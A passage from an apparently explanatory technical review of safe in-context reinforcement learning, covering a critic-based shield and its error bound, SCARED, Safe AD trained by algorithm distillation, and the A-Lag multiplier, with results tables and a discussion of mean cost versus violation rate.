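The researchers prove a bound on how the barrier value changes from one step to the next. Let $b_t$ be the barrier value of the action the agent takes, and let $b_{t+1}$ be the highest value among the actions it considers at the next step. Then

$$b_{t+1} \;\ge\; b_t - \Delta_t - L\,\varepsilon$$

The first error term, $\Delta_t$, measures how inconsistent the critic's estimates are with each other. Each estimate should be at least as large as the cost of the next step plus the critic's estimate of the remaining cost. If the critic predicts a total cost of 2 for an action, but the action costs 1 and the critic then predicts a further 1.5, the first estimate was 0.5 too low. The second term accounts for error in a model that predicts the next summary $z_{t+1}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error, and $L$ limits how sharply the critic's estimate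 can change when the summary changes.

With perfect networks, taking an action that fits the budget would always leave at least one such action at the next step. With imperfect networks, errors add up. If at least one action fits the budget at the start, the episode's total cost exceeds the budget by at most the sum of these errors over all steps, plus a further term for every step at which the agent does not choose the lowest-cost available action. An error of 0.1 units per step could put a 75-step episode 7.5 units over budget.

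These errors aren't small in practice. In the tests, a closely related condition on the critic's estimates held at 90% of steps with Ant but only 71% with HalfCheetah. The bound also applies to the exact remaining budget, whereas the shield that the researchers ran used an enlarged one. They state that their analysis doesn't certify safety when the shield and the policy operate together.

### Results with the shield

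The table compares the shielded agent with SCARED, averaged over a range of budgets.

| Environment | Total return | Mean episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point robot | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

The researchers compared the shield with their own earlier method, so poor tuning of the baseline is less of a worry than in the comparisons with SafeMeta. The mean cost stayed within the budget at most budget levels. The exceptions were mostly budgets close to zero, where even a small mistake is a violation.

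On the grid, the improvement needed both the shield and the prediction training. To train the critics, the researchers had also taught the network to predict the next state, reward and cost. Using both lowered the mean cost to 0.92, compared with 1.66 for SCARED. The mean cost was higher than SCARED's with only the prediction training (2.00) or only the shield (1.75).

The HalfCheetah agent became overcautious. The model made its largest prediction errors in that environment, and at about 20% of the steps where the agent still had safety budget left, every sampled movement appeared to exceed it. Sampling 16 movements instead of 8 made almost no difference.

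The shield increased the point robot's costs until the third episode and the car's until the second. The agent knows least about its task in these early episodes. A critic can't account for an obstacle that the agent has no evidence of, so a shield built this way protects best after the agent has already explored.

### Costs rise when a trial outlasts training

The point robot and the car trained on records of about 20 episodes, then ran for 100 without any change to their weights. The input never grew beyond the trained length, because the oldest steps dropped out of the record. The point robot still deteriorated between episodes 20 and 100, with its average return falling from 0.64 to 0.34 and its cost per episode rising from 1.7 to 11.5. The car almost stopped reaching its goal, and its return fell from 0.91 in episode 20 to 0.05 in episode 100.

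The same thing happened on the grid, where an agent trained on records of about 10 episodes did better in the tenth episode than one trained on records of about 50. By the fiftieth episode, the first agent's cost had risen to 4.7 per episode, while the second agent's was 0.6.

RL² also got worse when its trials ran longer than those in training, but it only lost reward. Here, a robot that had been safe for weeks could become dangerous without any change to its weights or surroundings, and an engineer who had tested it for only 20 episodes would have no warning.

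### Learning from a record of learning

SCARED has to act in the training tasks and cause harm there before it can learn to avoid it. Algorithm distillation learns from records that another agent has already made. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the record up to that point. For $N$ tasks, the loss is

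$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \,\big|\, h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history of task $n$ so far and $o_t^{(n)}$ is the current observation.

In these records, the policy gets better over time. To predict the next action well, the network has to infer the learner's current skill and how it will improve slightly next. When the trained network acts in a new task, it continues its own record in the same way, so its behaviour improves although its weights don't change. The input must cover several episodes, since a shorter excerpt wouldn't show any improvement. Expert records work less well because an expert has nothing left to find out, and a network trained only on them did poorly on a ten-armed bandit.

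An experiment on the same bandit compared the distilled agent with RL², which learns by maximizing reward directly. In training, the good arms were nearly always odd-numbered. When they were mostly even-numbered instead, the distilled agent did better than RL².

Moeini and colleagues used a safety version of this method, Safe AD, as a baseline for SCARED. They trained it to imitate the records of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that penalizes unsafe behavior. Safe AD did fairly well on the grid but failed elsewhere. Its returns with HalfCheetah and Ant were negative in every episode, and its car rarely reached the goal. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* revisits this failure and notes that Safe AD had trained on only 8 tasks per environment. SCARED's lead over Safe AD is therefore weak evidence that training on reward works better than imitation.

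### A teacher that searches within its budget

The records may also have shown the wrong behaviour. An algorithm that trains under one fixed cost limit shows how a policy improves, but not how to look for a hidden goal while incurring little cost or what to do when little of the budget is left. The researchers therefore replaced it with a teacher designed to show both. The teacher, which has the same information as the student, searches until it learns something decisive about the task, and then an expert policy uses that knowledge within the remaining budget.

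The researchers wrote the search rule by hand for each environment. On the grid, which now had 13 by 13 cells and 50 obstacles, the teacher tries a new move with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\min\left(\frac{B}{B_{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

and otherwise waits, where $B$ is the remaining budget and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget in use, 15. With 5 units left, it tries something new 40% of the time. It never repeats a move that has incurred a cost. After waiting twice in a row it must try a move, so it goes on exploring even when it has no budget left. In the point and car tasks, the teacher drives through a series of unvisited places and makes wider detours around known hazards once it has used half its budget. In the running tasks, it raises its speed every 25 steps, as long as it can afford another test, until it incurs a cost. It thus finds the hidden speed limit by breaking it.

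The student's exploration therefore comes from a rule that people wrote, much as in Ni and Kamgarpour's method. But the student only imitates the rule, and it isn't guaranteed to follow it in a task unlike those in the records. The teacher isn't always safe either. Half of the records came from a strong expert and half from a deliberately weaker one. Depending on the environment, the teacher went over budget in 5% to 13% of episodes with the strong expert and in 5% to 33% with the weak one.

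In some records the teacher always started with the largest budget, and in others the budget varied. On the grid, students trained on varied budgets had higher returns, and their mean cost was about 0.8 lower per episode. In the other environments, varied budgets usually raised the return, but the cost rose in some cases and fell in others.

### A-Lag: a price that changes between episodes

The new student, still called Safe AD, receives its remaining budget as an input. If it overspends, it can respond only in ways it picked up from the records. A-Lag adds a correction from outside the network. It trains one extra output, $\hat c(a)$, to predict the immediate cost of each action, and makes costly actions less likely:

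$$\pi_\lambda(a) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(a)\, \exp\big(-\lambda\, \hat c(a)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that changes while the agent is in use. It starts at zero in each new task, and after episode $k$ it becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\, \frac{G_c(\tau_k) - B_0}{B_{\max}}$$

where $B_0$ is the budget for each episode and the result always stays between zero and a fixed maximum. On the grid, the step size $\eta$ is 1. If the agent has a budget of 6 and spends 12, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.4. An action with a predicted cost of 2 then has only 45% of its former weight compared with a harmless one. If the next episode costs 3, $\lambda$ falls to 0.2.

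The researchers prove that for any fixed record, raising $\lambda$ never raises the expected predicted cost:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat c] = -\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat c) \le 0$$

This concerns only the predicted cost of the next step. A movement that does no harm now but makes a fall unavoidable two steps later can have a predicted cost of zero, whatever the multiplier. The shield's critics estimate the cost of the whole remaining episode. A different action also leads to a different record, so an episode's actual cost can rise when $\lambda$ rises.

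$\lambda$ is zero throughout the first episode and responds only to costs already incurred, so it corrects the agent's behavior only after the damage is done. In every environment, A-Lag went over budget less often and by less after the first episode.

### Lower mean cost, more violations

The table gives results on new tasks, averaged over three training runs. Each cell lists Safe AD first, then A-Lag. The return is the average over the last three episodes, and the other figures cover all episodes. The violation rate is the share of episodes over budget, and the excess cost is the average overshoot, with episodes within budget counted as zero.

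| Environment | Return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.894 / 0.832 | 3.85 / 3.45 | 0.229 / 0.180 | 0.60 / 0.39 |
| Point robot | 0.173 / 0.164 | 10.04 / 9.69 | 0.139 / 0.137 | 4.20 / 3.88 |
| Car | 0.489 / 0.461 | 14.77 / 11.80 | 0.207 / 0.164 | 5.84 / 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 / 218.5 | 3.70 / 3.59 | 0.123 / 0.158 | 2.46 / 1.99 |
| Ant | 350.9 / 286.4 | 5.55 / 4.08 | 0.356 / 0.184 | 2.17 / 2.23 |

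A-Lag had the lower mean cost in all five environments, but in HalfCheetah it went over budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes compared with 12.3%.

This is possible because the budget differed from trial to trial. Suppose one owner accepts 2 broken dishes per meal and another accepts 10. A robot that breaks 2 per meal in the first kitchen and 8 in the second averages 5 and stays within both budgets. A robot that breaks 4 per meal in each kitchen has a lower average but breaks twice as many as the first owner allows. Even with a single budget, the average can stay within it when a few episodes go far over, if many others stay well under.

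The violation rate can mislead too, because it counts a slight overshoot and a disastrous one equally. The two measures are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[[G_c - B_0]_+\big] = \Pr(G_c > B_0)\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\big[G_c - B_0 \,\big|\, G_c > B_0\big]$$

With Ant, A-Lag exceeded its budget about half as often as Safe AD, in 18.4% of episodes compared with 35.6%, but its average overshoot was about 12 units compared with 6. The excess cost per episode was therefore about 2.2 for both. With HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded its budget more often than Safe AD but by less, about 13 units compared with 20, and its excess cost was lower. A user who can tolerate frequent small overshoots but not large ones would prefer Safe AD with Ant and A-Lag with HalfCheetah.

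### How much the multiplier contributes

The researchers also ran the A-Lag agent with its multiplier held at zero. On Ant, its violation rate was 21.0%, far below Safe AD's 35.6%, although both agents had learned to choose actions from the same records with the same loss. Most of the gap must therefore come from chance differences in training. Switching the multiplier on lowered the violation rate slightly further, to 18.4%, but made the violations more severe, raising the mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08 and the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23.

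In the other four environments, the multiplier lowered the mean cost and the excess cost. The violation rate fell in all five, though hardly at all with the point robot. The clearest gains were on the grid and with the car, where the agent traded some return for them. A-Lag did not beat Safe AD on both return and violation rate in any environment.

The result also depends on the records. Another experiment used half as many records per task and varied the share from the strong expert. A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in 16 of the 25 combinations of environment and share. But in Ant, with records from weak experts only, A-Lag's mean cost was 19.0, about three times Safe AD's.

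*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* doesn't include SCARED or the shield in these tests, because both learn by acting in the training tasks instead of from fixed records. The tests also use a larger grid, so their results can't be compared directly with the earlier scores of SCARED and the shield. The shield's main results are mean costs, so its 74% reduction with Ant doesn't measure how often the robot still broke the speed limit for longer than its budget allowed.
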